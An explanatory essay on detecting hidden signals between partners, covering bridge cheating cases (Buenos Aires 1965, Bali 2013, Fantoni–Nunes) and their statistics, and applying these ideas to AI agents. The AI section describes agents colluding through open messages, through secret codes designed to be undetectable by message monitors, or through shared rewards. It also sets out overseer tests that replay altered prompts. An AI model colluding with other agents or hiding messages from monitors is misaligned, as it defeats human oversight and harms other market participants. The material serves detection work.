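# Detecting hidden signals between partners in bridge, poker and casinos, and what carries over to AI agents

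## How partners pass hidden signals, and what an overseer can see

Collusion is secret cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others in the same game or market. In card games it often depends on a covert signal, which is an act or message carrying information that the sender wants only one partner to understand. A code is the private rule that gives the signal its meaning. A cough can be a covert signal, and so can the angle of a card on the table or how long a player takes to bet. Bridge federations, online poker rooms and casinos have long tried to catch colluders. AI agents now raise a similar problem because they negotiate and trade with one another in written messages, which two of them could use to collude against everyone else.

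### Bridge and its legal signals

Four people play bridge in two fixed partnerships, and each player holds thirteen cards that nobody else can see. The players first take turns to bid in an auction. A bidder promises to win a certain number of tricks, with a named suit as trumps or with no trumps. The last and highest bid becomes the contract, and one member of the side that made it, the declarer, has to fulfil it. Thirteen tricks follow, each made up of one card from each hand, and the best card wins the trick.

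The defender on the declarer's left makes the opening lead before seeing any other hand. The declarer's partner, called the dummy, then lays their whole hand face up on the table, and the declarer plays the cards from both hands. The declarer therefore knows all twenty-six of their side's cards. Each defender also sees twenty-six cards, their own thirteen and the dummy's, but must work out how the other twenty-six are divided between their partner and the declarer. One fact about the partner's hand, such as whether it contains the king of the suit just led, can settle what the defender should do next.

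Bridge tournaments usually use the duplicate format, in which many tables play the same deals and a pair's score depends on how it did against others who held the same cards. This removes much of the luck of the deal. It also leaves a record of what other players did in the same position, which helps anyone judging whether a lead or bid was strange.

Bridge partners may exchange information only through their bids and cards, and they may not hide what these mean from their opponents. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (Boonstra and Meester, 2024) describes a common agreement about leads. The player leads the lowest card from a suit containing an honour (an ace, king, queen or jack, and sometimes the ten) and the second highest from a suit without one. A player would therefore lead the 2 from A-9-7-6-2 and the 7 from 9-7-6-2. The lead gives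 the partner a clue about whether the suit contains an honour, and the declarer, who is entitled to know the agreement, gets the same clue.

Law 40 of bridge, *Partnership Understandings*, governs agreements between partners. The information they exchange must come from the calls, plays and conditions of the current deal, and each pair must make its methods available to the opponents. Players may depart from their announced methods as long as partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. If a player keeps departing in the same way, partner comes to expect it, and the pair then has an implicit understanding that it must disclose, even if the two have never discussed it. If concealment damages the other side, the tournament director adjusts the score.

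Under the current *Law 73* (2024), players must not communicate, or try to, by any means other than calls and plays, apart from exceptions that the laws specifically authorise. Section B of the older version, *Communication, Tempo and Deception*, barred partners from communicating through the manner of a call or play, through remarks and gestures, or through questions asked or not asked. The "gravest possible offence" was to exchange information by prearranged methods that the laws did not sanction. The World Bridge Federation shortened this text in a revision that took effect on 1 January 2024, according to its *Changes to the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge* (2023). Boonstra and Meester point out that signalling through sounds, gestures or card orientation remains illegal even if the pair announces what the signals mean.

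The offence is using a forbidden or undisclosed channel, even if the information itself is ordinary. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018), the alleged code used the angle of the led card to show whether the leader held a high honour in that suit. A player can legally show much the same thing by choosing whether to lead the 2 or the 7.

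Bridge players also give information away by accident. A player who thinks for a long time and then passes reveals to partner that the decision was close. Under the laws, this is unauthorised information, meaning it reached the partner by a route the rules forbid, and the partner must carefully avoid taking advantage of it. An unintentional change of tempo is generally not an infraction, and the opponents may draw conclusions from it at their own risk. Anyone looking for covert signals therefore has to distinguish them from many accidental ones.

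### Poker and blackjack

In Texas hold 'em, the best-known form of poker, each player receives two private hole cards. The dealer then turns up five shared cards, first three together and then two more one at a time. Players bet before the first three appear and again after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise it. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins. Most of the skill lies in estimating what the others hold. Two players who tell each other their hole cards each know four private cards instead of two, and they can also take turns raising to pressure a third player caught between them into folding.

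Poker has no partnerships, so it has no legal signals between partners. The Poker TDA, an association of tournament directors, states in its rule on ethical play that "Poker is an individual game." Its rule of one player to a hand prohibits players from showing their cards to another player or discussing strategy with anyone during play. Soft play, which means going easy on a particular opponent, brings penalties that can include disqualification. Chip dumping, which means losing chips to an accomplice on purpose, and other forms of collusion always bring disqualification. Directors still have to use judgement. For example, a player who holds the one unbeatable hand and acts last in the final round could bet for a chance of profit at no risk. Checking, or declining to bet, therefore looks like soft play, but under the rules it is not an automatic violation.

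A bridge director knows who the partners are and has to find out whether some of their communication is illegal. In a poker room, any communication about a live hand is illegal, but the overseer isn't told which players are partners.

In blackjack, unlike bridge and poker, the players compete with the casino's dealer rather than one another. Each tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The cards come from a shoe, a box that usually holds several shuffled decks, and used cards stay out of it until the next shuffle, so every card dealt changes the odds for the next hand. The player benefits when many tens and aces remain, because a two-card 21, which pays a bonus, becomes more likely, and the dealer, who must keep drawing on low totals under house rules, goes over 21 more often. A player who keeps count can therefore bet little when the remaining cards are unfavorable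 and heavily when they are favorable. Since a sudden jump in stakes attracts attention, a team may split the work, with one member counting at low stakes and signalling to another who comes in and bets high. The casino could work out everything the signal conveys from the cards on its own table, but the team hides the fact that its members are working together.

### Where the evidence appears

An overseer can find evidence of a hidden partnership in the signal, the partner's decisions, the results, or links between the people involved.

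Investigators who study the signal look for a match between something a player does and the cards that player holds. They need the record of the deal and either a recording or a reliable witness. A good match can expose the code the partners used. But players make many gestures, and anyone who compares enough of them with enough possible meanings will find a match by luck. A match is therefore much stronger evidence if it also holds on deals that played no part in suggesting it.

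A player's decisions can be evidence of a hidden signal from their partner even if nobody finds the signal itself. Every defender makes an odd opening lead now and then, but it is suspicious when a defender's odd leads keep landing in partner's best suit. An overseer needs many deals to establish such a pattern, and some standard of what a normal choice would have been. Even a strong pattern doesn't show how the information was passed. It may not show that the partner sent anything, since a player who had peeked at the cards would make the same choices.

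Bridge law now recognises evidence from both a player's manner and a player's actions. According to the Fantoni and Nunes award, the older Law 73 required that the players had arranged an illicit method beforehand and had used it to exchange information. The revised Law 89, which took effect together with the new Law 73, makes an attempt to convey information by prohibited means an offence in itself. It also allows statistical analysis to establish a charge as well as support one. Grounds for a finding may include a significant correlation between a player's manner and that player's own cards, or between a player's anomalous actions and the cards of the partner or an opponent, regardless of what the partner did next or how the deal turned out.

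This makes the accuser's task much easier, but it could also implicate honest players. They take longer over difficult hands, so their tempo will correlate with their cards too. The law provides only that such a correlation "may" be grounds for a finding, so a tribunal must still distinguish a code from ordinary thinking.

Victims notice the results first, but results are weak evidence of cheating. Strong pairs can win without cheating, a poker player can be lucky for months, and cheats who play badly may still lose. A signal does not affect the score if the partner misses it or if it makes no difference on that deal. Unusual winnings are more useful for screening, which ranks suspects for closer investigation, than for proving guilt.

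How strongly a link between two players suggests collusion depends on the game. In bridge it suggests nothing, because partners enter openly as a pair. In online poker, where each player is supposed to play only for themselves, the first clue may be a shared address or past transfers of money between two accounts. In a casino, it may be that two people act like strangers at the table but leave in the same car. However, friends and married couples also play at the same tables, so a link alone shows only that two players know each other.

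### What an operator can log about an AI agent

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, chooses what to do next. The surrounding software gives the model a prompt containing its instructions, a description of the situation and often the agent's own earlier notes. The model's reply may include a message to another agent, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that the software carries out, such as placing an order or looking up a price. The software puts the result into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

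Nearly everything AI agents send and receive passes through the operator's systems as text. The operator can therefore store every prompt, message and tool call with its time, which gives a fuller record than any casino has of its customers. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses a test that these logs make possible. An overseer takes a prompt that an agent actually received, changes one message in it, and gives the result to a fresh copy of the same model to see whether the decision changes. A tournament director can't repeat a deal with only the partner's gesture changed, because the player would remember the deal.

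An outside overseer may see much less. If two companies each send an agent to trade on the same marketplace, the marketplace's host sees only the offers and the messages that cross its own system. It cannot see either agent's prompt, including any private instructions or stored notes, so it cannot replay a decision faithfully. Each company has the full log of its own agent but sees only the outward behaviour of the other. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot record the model's internal numerical states, although the firm that runs the model can.

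If somebody wrote a code into an agent's instructions, the operator can find it by reading the prompt. But two agents might instead acquire a convention in training, or develop one through repeated dealings, as bridge partners develop an implicit understanding. Even a complete log may then contain no statement of the convention.

### Three forms of collusion between agents

Denamganaï separates collusion between agents into three forms, according to where the evidence appears. In the simplest form, agents collude openly in their messages. For example, two sellers might agree in writing not to go below a certain price, and anyone who reads the messages can catch them. A message-only monitor, which reads what agents write but does not test how the recipients respond, is suited to this case.

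In the second form, the agents use a private code, and their messages look like ordinary remarks. Language models make such codes practical, and if the agents share a secret that the overseer lacks, the code can even be undetectable to anyone reading the messages. When coded messages follow the same distribution as innocent ones, a colluding agent is exactly as likely as an honest one to send any given message, so a monitor cannot do better than chance by reading them. Many codes do not meet this condition. In Denamganaï's simulated market, one seller uses the first letter of its message to tell another whether to hold or lower its price, and someone who thought to compare first letters with later prices could find the rule.

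If the code is secure, the evidence has to come from what the partner does. Denamganaï borrows two terms from a 2019 study of communication between artificial agents by Lowe and colleagues. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or what it does. Positive listening means that an agent behaves differently because of another's message. The two grounds in Law 89 divide in much the same way, between the player's manner and the informed decision. The distinction matters for assigning blame because a message can carry hidden information that no partner acts on.

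Collusion of the third form needs no covert signal. If two sellers each earn a bonus on their combined profit, both have a reason to avoid undercutting the other, and their messages can stay entirely neutral. Monitoring the messages or testing how the partner reacts to their wording would therefore reveal nothing. An overseer would have to examine the prices or the arrangement that ties the rewards together. Similarly, two poker players who have agreed to split their winnings have good reason to avoid competing with each other, and they can do so without signaling.

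## Bridge players accused from what observers saw: Buenos Aires 1965 and Bali 2013

At the world championships in Buenos Aires in 1965 and Bali in 2013, players became suspicious of how their opponents behaved at the table, then tried to match that behaviour to the cards. Both times the World Bridge Federation (WBF), which governs the international game, found a pair guilty and banned them. Another body later decided in each pair's favour, but only the British inquiry into the 1965 case looked at whether the players had cheated.

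### Fingers and hearts in Buenos Aires

Italy, Great Britain, North America and Argentina contested the 1965 Bermuda Bowl, the world team championship, and each team played 144 deals against each of the others. On Monday 17 May, Terence Reese and Boris Schapiro of Britain played against B. Jay Becker and Dorothy Hayden of North America. Becker's account appears in *The Great Bridge Scandal* (Truscott, 2004). Alan Truscott, the bridge editor of *The New York Times* and a witness against the British pair, wrote the book to argue that they were guilty.

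About a third of the way through the evening, Becker noticed Reese holding his cards with two fingers spread in a V in front of them. Schapiro was doing the same on the same deal. The number of fingers kept changing from deal to deal. Nearly two hours after play ended, Becker told Hayden that he thought the British pair had cheated them, and demonstrated the grips with a pack of cards. He could not tell her which grip went with which cards, because he had not written this down or memorised it. Hayden had noticed nothing, and doubted that anyone would signal so openly. They played the same opponents again on Thursday for fourteen deals, and Becker wrote that by then the changing fingers were so obvious that he did not need to ask whether she saw them.

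Truscott watched too, and the three compared what they had seen. According to the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL)'s history of the affair, they concluded that the fingers showed how many hearts a player held. Two fingers meant two or five hearts and three fingers meant three or six, depending on whether the player held them together or spread them. This would help a pair decide during the auction whether they had enough hearts between them to make hearts trumps. It would help a defender even more, because a defender can already see their own hearts and the dummy's. If they also knew how many their partner had, they could subtract the total from the thirteen in the pack to work out how many the declarer held.

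The North American captain, John Gerber, took the accusation to the British captain, Ralph Swimer, and to Geoffrey Butler, who chaired both the British Bridge League and the WBF's Appeals Committee. Butler also made his own observations. A championship source told The Press, in *Bridge Cheating Well Documented* (1965), that the evidence combined observation sessions, photographs and a study of the hands. TheSource also said that one player toyed with his pipe while the other signalled with his fingers, which differs from the code the three witnesses described.

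On the last day of the championship, the WBF's Executive Committee found Reese and Schapiro guilty by ten votes to none, with one member abstaining and one absent. Swimer then conceded the match against Argentina, which Britain had won by 380 to 184, and the match against North America, which Britain was leading by 288 to 242 with twenty deals to play.

### The argument over the play

The WBF passed its evidence to the British Bridge League, which set up an inquiry under a leading barrister, Sir John Foster, and General Lord Bourne, with two bridge experts to advise them. It reported after ten months, in the summer of 1966. Foster required the same standard of proof as in a criminal trial. According to the ACBL's summary, he thought the direct evidence of finger signals was strong but found the pair not guilty because he had reasonable doubt on two grounds. The first was the testimony of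 Sammy Kehela, who had coached the North American team and so had no obvious reason to help the British. The second was the record of the deals, in which Foster found no sign of foreknowledge of the heart suit in either the bidding or the play.

Both sides had argued hard over those deals. In *Story of an Accusation* (2004), which he wrote while the inquiry was sitting, Reese maintains that he and Schapiro were innocent. The book's technical appendix covers eight "committee hands", further hands that counsel for the British Bridge League put forward, and others that the defence introduced. Such a list is poor evidence for either side, since each can choose the deals that suit it. A fairer test would have compared the pair's choices on every deal they played with those of good players who knew nothing of the accusation.

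The lack of any visible effect counts in the pair's favour, but not heavily. On many deals, partner's heart length makes no difference to the right bid or card. On others, an expert could have worked it out from the auction, so a decision based on a signal would look like ordinary good play. Cheats that skilled might also avoid bids that only inside knowledge could explain. The match between fingers and hearts is harder to explain innocently, if the witnesses recorded it accurately, because an honest player has no reason to change grip according to the number of hearts in the hand. Bridge Bum's *Buenos Aires* describes the correlation as very high and the benefit to the pair as debatable.

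Foster's second ground would probably matter less today, because a finding under the revised laws of bridge no longer depends on what the partner did with the information.

According to Cohen's *The History of Cheating in Bridge (Part 1)*, David Rex-Taylor, a journalist and bridge publisher, claimed in 2005 that Reese had confessed to him forty years earlier. In this account, Reese and Schapiro signalled only to prove for a planned book that it could be done, and ignored each other's signals. That would reconcile the reported finger signals with the pair's play. Nobody has corroborated the story, and Schapiro's widow said that he denied the accusations until his death. Cohen read both Truscott's book and Reese's and found Truscott's more convincing.

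The WBF never accepted Foster's verdict. It reaffirmed its own in 1967, and in 1968 it told the British Bridge League that it would not accept the two players for that year's World Team Olympiad, so Britain stayed away. Later that year it restored the players to good standing, saying that three years' exclusion was punishment enough.

### Coughs in Bali

In September 2013, two doctors, Michael Elinescu and Entscho Wladow, played for Germany against the second United States team, USA II, in the final of the d'Orsi Senior Trophy in Bali. In The Spectator's *Bridge* (2014), the columnist recalled facing them at the 2011 European championships, where a partner whispered, "It's the German doctors, hold your cards up!" The partner was warning that they might look at opponents' cards, not that they signalled to each other by coughing.

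During the third set of deals, Eddie Wold of USA II marked the Germans' coughs on his convention card, the printed form on which a pair lists its methods. A forum thread, *The W-E affair and the videos on YouTube* (2014), quotes the team's formal complaint, in which its writer, Compton, describes entering Wold's marks in a spreadsheet and comparing them with the opening leads and the shapes of the hands to look for a code. In the resulting code, coughs at the start of the auction showed a short suit, one for clubs, two for diamonds and so on up the suits, and silence meant a balanced or nearly balanced hand. Coughs at the end of the auction used the same numbers to tell partner which suit to lead.

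*Coughing German 'cheats' shock genteel world of bridge* (Milmo, 2014) reports that the team voiced its suspicions during the match and the tournament referee arranged secret monitoring and video. Compton applied the code to the sixteen deals of the third set and then to the fifth set, which was played and filmed the next day. Only the fifth set tested the code, because the code came from the third set and was bound to fit it.

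Three videos on YouTube show fourteen deals from the fifth set, which gives twenty-eight German hands. After the verdict, a forum member with the username inquiry (2014) went through them in *apparently i am awful at statistics*. The player holding the hand coughed during the auction on all nine hands with a short suit and on none of the other nineteen. There are 6,906,900 ways to choose nine hands out of twenty-eight, so if the coughs had nothing to do with the cards, the chance that they would fall on exactly those nine hands was about one in 6.9 million. Another member assumed instead that a player had a fixed chance of 9/28 of coughing on any hand, and got one in 43 million. The first calculation is better, because it takes the amount of coughing as given and tests only whether the coughs went with the short suits. It is also still reasonably accurate if a sick player coughs in bouts,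 because short suits are dealt at random.

How often a hand has a short suit depends on the definition. Milmo describes a "shortage" as two or fewer cards, but about nine hands in ten contain a suit that short. In the complaint, silence is a sign of a balanced hand, which makes sense only if short means one card or none. Roughly 36 per cent of hands have such a suit, so nine out of twenty-eight is about what one would expect.

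The count includes only whether a player coughed, which is a looser test than checking whether the number of coughs matched the right suit, as the alleged code required. If the number had matched all nine times, that would have been strong further evidence, because luck alone would produce that result only about once in 260,000 attempts.

The German federation argued that Bali's humidity and the air conditioning had left almost everyone in the hall coughing, and that Wladow also had an asthmatic cough. This explains the coughing, but not why the two men coughed on some hands and not others. Members of the forum also pointed out that the play of a deal takes longer than the auction, so a sick player should do much of their coughing during the play. The coughs they discussed clustered around the auction and the opening lead, when information about a hand is most useful to partner.

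### The rulings on the German pair

A WBF Disciplinary Commission heard the case in Dallas on 21 and 22 March 2014. Elinescu and Wladow refused to attend, claiming they could not get a fair trial with an American chairman and an American prosecutor. The commission found that they had systematically used coughs to show short suits and suggest leads, according to an extract of the ruling published by the Neapolitan Club, a bridge news site. The commission banned each of them from WBF events for ten years and banned them for life from playing together in those events. An appeal tribunal in Lausanne upheld both bans on 16 July, as CSB News reported in *Disciplinary Matters Ruling of the WBF Appeal Tribunal* (2014). By October the WBF had removed the German team from the standings and given USA II the gold medals, according to the English Bridge Union's *German 'cheating pair' and teammates stripped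 of medals* (2014).

The players then went to the German courts, which dealt with the federations' authority over them. In March 2017 a Cologne court struck down the German federation's own bans but dismissed the claim against the WBF, holding that the players should have gone to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. On 15 November 2017 the Düsseldorf appeal court decided that the two, as individuals, were not subject to WBF sanctions. Harris (2017), the WBF's general counsel, reported in *Disciplinary Matters Michael Elinescu–Entscho Wladow* that the court also ordered the German federation to readmit them, refused to restore their medals and did not consider whether they had cheated.

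Accounts differ on whether the players were owed compensation. Harris wrote that the court declined to award economic damages, but according to the German federation's summary, both federations owed compensation. Neapolitan Club's *New Verdict Issued in Elinescu-Wladow Case* (2021) reports that on 17 February 2021 the Düsseldorf court dismissed all the players' monetary claims against the German federation.

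### What the watchers knew

Bali was the better test because the accusers had a written code before the fifth set began, so its predictions could fail. In Buenos Aires, Becker came away from his first evening with a suspicion but no data, and the witnesses worked out the heart code only by comparing later observations. The observations that suggested the code could not also confirm it. Butler's observations provided some check, though he knew of the accusation when he made them.

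Truscott's book also cites the written notes of Don Oakie, an American player who had watched Reese and Schapiro in Turin in 1960. If Oakie recorded their finger positions before anyone suspected a code about hearts, a match with the Turin deals would be valuable evidence, because the suspected code could not have influenced his notes. But Truscott was the pair's chief accuser and had no reason to publish the notes if they didn't match. Observers in Buenos Aires also reported that Reese did not vary his grip in this way with a different partner. This comparison is useful, but the observers knew which partnership they were watching.

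An observer who expects a signal can honestly report one that was never sent. Players change their grip on their cards as they sort them, reach for a drink or think. An observer who knows the code and can see the cards has to decide which grip was the signal, and will tend to remember the one that matches the hand.

If a player's grip has nothing to do with their hearts, a watcher who notes one grip per deal, at a fixed moment, will find that it matches the number of hearts by luck at most 29 per cent of the time. That is how often a player holds exactly three hearts, the most common number. If the player passes through the grips for two, three and four hearts on every deal, and the watcher counts whichever one is right, the match rate rises to 73 per cent. Both watchers could report 20 matches in a row, but the odds of that happening by luck are one in 70 billion for the first and about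 one in 500 for the second.

Observers have less room for interpretation when recording coughs than when recording finger positions, but they must still decide whether clearing the throat counts, whether two quick coughs are one signal or two, and when the auction has started. Video helps because several people can check the same sound, but not if they all have the hand records open while they listen.

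In the thread that inquiry started, a member called Trinidad described how to prevent this. An observer who knows the code but not the cards uses the coughs to predict the short suit and the lead for each hand, and writes both down. Nobody compares the sheet with the hand records until the session is over. The published extract of the WBF ruling does not describe how the monitor in Bali worked, and inquiry's count, made when the allegation was already public, was not a blind test of this kind. In Buenos Aires, Becker and Hayden had the advantage as observers that they could not see their opponents' cards from their seats during the auction. Spectators looked down on the table from wooden staging around it, so some of them may have seen a player's fingers and heart cards at the same time.

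Neither case established much about effects on play. Foster looked for them in the Buenos Aires case and found none. In Bali the accusers compared the coughs with the opening leads, but a player may have had good reasons to lead the suit his partner's coughs suggested anyway. The extract of the ruling relies on the communication and its intended advantage, and does not identify a deal that the pair won because of the coughs.

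### Screens and bidding boxes

Organisers have also tried to block the signals. Players who bid aloud can pass information through tone, volume or choice of words. With bidding boxes, they show printed cards instead of speaking. The boxes were invented in Sweden in 1962 and reached a world championship in 1970, according to CSB News' *Bridge History*. A player can still put a card down slowly, loudly or at an angle, so the World Bridge Federation's *WBF General Conditions of Contest* specify where each card goes on the bidding tray and that players should place it as quietly as possible.

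The Bermuda Bowl first used screens in 1975. A screen stands diagonally across the table, with North and East on one side and South and West on the other, so each player sits beside an opponent and cannot see their partner. During the auction, the opening in the screen stays shut and players pass their bids under the screen on a tray. This would defeat a finger code in the bidding. It also makes hesitations harder to interpret, because both players on one side bid before the tray moves, and a player's partner cannot be sure which of the two was slow. The WBF recommends varying the time taken to return the tray to obscure hesitations further.

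After the opening lead, the players open the flap in the screen because they need to see the cards. They still cannot see their partner's face, but they can see how their partner puts a card down, which was the issue in the later case against Fantoni and Nunes. Screens also do not block sound. Accusers alleged a code of sniffs and coughs at the American team trials in 1976, although Cohen notes in *The History of Cheating in Bridge (Part 2)* that nobody produced concrete proof.

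The first screens did not reach the floor, as they do now. At that 1975 championship, a reporter, Bruce Keidan, noticed the Italian player Gianfranco Facchini apparently signalling to his partner, Sergio Zucchelli, by touching Zucchelli's feet under the table. Forty years later, the Israeli pair Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz signalled with the board, the holder for the cards. Cohen explains in *The History of Cheating in Bridge (Part 4)* that the player who removed the bidding tray put the board back in a position that showed which suit he wanted his partner to lead.

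Rules on who may move the tray or lift the flap became a serious matter after that. The Spectator's *Bridge* (2019) describes opponents at the European championships angrily calling the director because the columnist's partner had absent-mindedly removed the tray, which was the opponents' job.

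## Fantoni and Nunes: a bridge code tested in court

In June 2014, Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, two Italian professionals who played for Monaco, made their opening leads on camera at the European championships in Opatija, Croatia. The following year, when they ranked first and second in the world, other players accused them of signalling by the way they placed those cards on the table. The case ended at the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, where the accusers lost despite having far stronger statistics than anyone had produced in Buenos Aires or Bali. The court's award includes both sides' figures.

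### Vertical and horizontal cards

Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched videos of the championships and thought the two men put down their leads unnaturally. Some cards lay lengthways from the player's viewpoint (vertical) and others sideways (horizontal). The match against Russia alone gave her the idea that this was a signal. She concluded from the matches against Poland, the Netherlands and England that a vertical card meant the leader still held an unseen ace, king or queen in the suit. A player leading the 2 from K-8-5-2 would place it vertically, and one leading the 7 from 9-7-6-2 would place it horizontally. She then checked the rule on the Polish match again and on two new ones, against Norway and Sweden.

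In September 2015 Mevius sent her findings to Kit Woolsey, an American expert, without telling him which matches she had used. Woolsey added that, in a contract with trumps, the card would also be vertical if it was a singleton, the leader's only card in a suit other than trumps. Partner would want to know this, because a player with no cards left in a suit can trump the next round of it. In ten of Monaco's thirteen matches, Woolsey found that the rule correctly predicted 82 of 85 leads.

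Investigators appointed by the European Bridge League (EBL), which runs the championships, examined 323 defensive cards, including leads and cards played by the leader's partner. The rule matched about 97 per cent of the leads but only 85 per cent of the cards played after the first trick. The EBL then built its formal case on the opening leads alone. It said it did this to save its volunteer experts work, but the players said it did so to raise the match rate.

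### Balls in an urn

One of those experts, Nicolas Hammond, examined all thirteen matches. Fantoni and Nunes were due to lead on 114 deals. Hammond dropped one deal that everyone passed and another on which Fantoni moved the card several times. He classed each of the remaining 112 leads as vertical or horizontal, whichever was closer, even when the card was plainly diagonal.

| | Vertical | Horizontal | Total |
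|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen ace, king or queen | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| No unseen ace, king or queen | 5 | 62 | 67 |
| Total | 47 | 65 | 112 |

If the angle of the card had nothing to do with the player's hand, the 47 vertical cards would be a random selection from the 112 leads, 45 with a high honour and 67 without. On average, about 19 of the 47 would be with a high honour. The chance of exactly 42 is the number of ways to choose 42 of the 45 leads with a high honour (14,190) times the number of ways to choose 5 of the other 67 (9,657,648), divided by the number of ways to choose any 47 of the 112 (about 9.26 × 10^31). This is about 1 in 6.75 × 10^20. Including the chances of 43, 44 and 45 raises the total by only about half a per cent.

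Hammond tilted this count in the players' favour by including seven singletons while ignoring Woolsey's rule about them. A singleton is the player's only card in its suit, so it can never come with an unseen honour, and every vertical singleton counted as evidence against the code. Without the singletons, 42 of 43 vertical leads came with a high honour, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6.7 × 10^23.

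The urn calculation gives the chance of the pattern if the players placed their cards at random, not the chance that they were innocent. Marjolaine Viret, an expert for the players, accused the EBL's experts of confusing the two, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose a forensic test wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, and investigators run it on a country of fifty million people. About fifty innocent people will match, so a match alone is poor evidence against any one of them. To judge guilt, a tribunal also needs to know how plausible the accusation was before the evidence was considered and how well it explains that evidence.

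### The likelihood ratio

Boonstra and Meester later reanalyzed the case by comparing the hypothesis that the players used the alleged code with the hypothesis that the angles were random and independent of the cards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the players used the code than if the angles were random.

Let n be the number of leads, m the number that match the code, and h the number of horizontal cards. Players who use a code may slip or sometimes choose not to signal, so suppose that each lead follows it with probability p. The probability of the exact sequence of vertical and horizontal cards on the videos is then

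p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m).

If the angles are random, each card lies horizontally with some fixed probability q, and the same sequence has probability q^h × (1 − q)^(n − h). Nobody knows what q would be for these two players, so Boonstra and Meester give every value from 0 to 1 equal weight and take the average:

∫ q^h (1 − q)^(n − h) dq, from q = 0 to q = 1, which equals h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

With 85 leads, 45 of them horizontal, the chance probability is about 4.0 × 10^−27. Boonstra and Meester set p at 0.9, which gives Woolsey's 82 matches and three misfits a probability of 0.9^82 × 0.1^3, or about 1.8 × 10^−7. Dividing this by the chance probability gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 × 10^19.

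Boonstra and Meester also report about 4 × 10^19, but they give the number of matches in the text as 83. For 83 matches, the formula gives 4.0 × 10^20, which is nine times as much. The 83 is evidently a misprint, because their result follows from 82, Woolsey's count.

The result depends little on the exact assumptions. Using the value of q that most favors the random explanation, instead of averaging over q, lowers the ratio only to about 6 × 10^18. Boonstra and Meester write that a higher p would make the ratio larger still, but this is true only until p reaches about 0.96. The ratio then falls, reaching zero when p is 1, because a single misfit rules out a code that the players never break.

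### How many codes could there be?

The likelihood ratio has to be combined with the odds of cheating before anyone saw the evidence. Take a 1 per cent chance that a pair in such an event is cheating by the angle of its leads. They might have used some other code, so this 1 per cent has to cover all the codes they could have chosen. Professor Greg Lawler, another of the EBL's experts, allowed for up to a million. If each was equally likely, the odds that the pair used this particular code, as against placing cards at random, began at about 1 to 100 million. The evidence turns them round:

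4.4 × 10^19 × (1 / 1,000,000) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.4 × 10^11.

The posterior odds (the odds after accounting for the evidence) are therefore more than 400 billion to 1 in favour of the code. They would fall to even only if there were more than 10^17 equally likely codes.

A million possible codes is a high estimate for this channel. Boonstra and Meester count a code as meaningful only if it gives the players a real advantage, is practical to use at the table, and needs only two positions of the card. A code for who holds the 2 of clubs does not qualify because that card hardly ever matters. They also describe a code whose meaning changes with the board number and depends on queens in other suits. It would be so hard to use that cheats would signal the ace instead. Software agents that exchange whole sentences could choose among far more codes, so the same evidence would be weaker.

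Spreading the prior over many codes also answers an objection pressed by the players' statistician, Miguel Angel Canela. He argued that data always confirm a hypothesis drawn from them, and called the practice "fishing for a hypothesis". To illustrate this, the defence produced its own codes. In one, the card was vertical if the suit contained both an ace and a 4, or a king, or five cards without a jack, or if Nunes led a singleton.

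There are 2^85, or about 3.9 × 10^25, possible patterns of vertical and horizontal cards over 85 leads, and someone with enough patience could write a rule to fit any of them. A rule written to fit all 85 real leads would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 × 10^22, higher than the alleged code's. But spreading the same 1 per cent prior probability evenly over all the patterns gives odds of about 120,000 to 1 against that rule. The high-honour code remains credible because it is simple and useful to a defender, and someone might have listed it before watching any videos.

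This defence depends on a judgement about which codes are useful, but that judgement matters much less with fresh data, meaning observations that played no part in forming the hypothesis. Mevius had used six of the thirteen matches, which left seven. The EBL's disciplinary committee accepted Canela's point and relied only on those seven. After removing three singletons and a card that changed position, the EBL had 59 leads. All 27 vertical cards came with an unseen high honour, and none of the 32 horizontal ones did. Under the urn model, the chance of a perfect split is about 1 in 4.8 × 10^16. Boonstra and Meester's formula gives a likelihood ratio of 5.8 × 10^15 for these 59 leads alone. Even with the full penalty for a million codes, the odds would be nearly 60 million to 1 in favour of this code.

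These seven matches were not a perfect blind test. Hammond knew the code when he judged the angles, and Woolsey's work, which covered some of the same matches, had suggested leaving out singletons. But Carlo Colombo, an expert for the players, measured the angles with a computer program. According to the EBL, he and Hammond disagreed about only one card.

### What the EBL had to prove

In July 2016 the disciplinary committee banned each player from EBL events for five years and from playing as a pair for life. The players appealed, and three arbitrators heard the case in April 2017 and decided it in an award dated 9 January 2018. They split two to one in the players' favour, according to a letter by the EBL's president, Yves Aubry, that Neapolitan Club (2018) published.

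Both sides accepted that the EBL had to prove its case to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction". The Court of Arbitration for Sport places this standard above the balance of probability (more likely true than false) and below proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard that Foster had applied to Reese and Schapiro. More serious charges need stronger proof, and the EBL alleged the gravest offence in bridge, so the arbitrators required a high level of certainty.

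Odds of hundreds of billions to one would meet any of these standards, so the choice of standard did not decide the case. The majority doubted the data and the hypothesis behind the odds. The old Law 73 required a prearranged method, and the majority took that to mean the exact rule the EBL described, applied to all opening leads. It then looked for leads and plays that did not fit that rule and found many.

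### Diagonal cards and missing cards

The majority's first complaint was that some leads were neither vertical nor horizontal. Colombo measured the angles of 113 cards, with 0 degrees as fully horizontal and 90 as fully vertical. Fifteen lay between 20 and 70 degrees, and the majority thought these would only mislead the leader's partner.

The other 98 cards lay within 20 degrees of horizontal or vertical, and none of the cards lay between 40 and 50 degrees, so a partner never had to judge one close to the halfway line. The clear signals would also still be useful if one in eight were unclear. Even if all fifteen diagonal cards were misfits, on top of the four misfits among the 105 leads that were not singletons, the code would still match 86 of the 105, compared with about 54 expected by luck. The probability of matching that many by luck is about 1 in 15 billion. Correcting for a million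 possible codes would raise it to 1 in 15,000, which is much weaker than the EBL's figures but still strong evidence against random placement.

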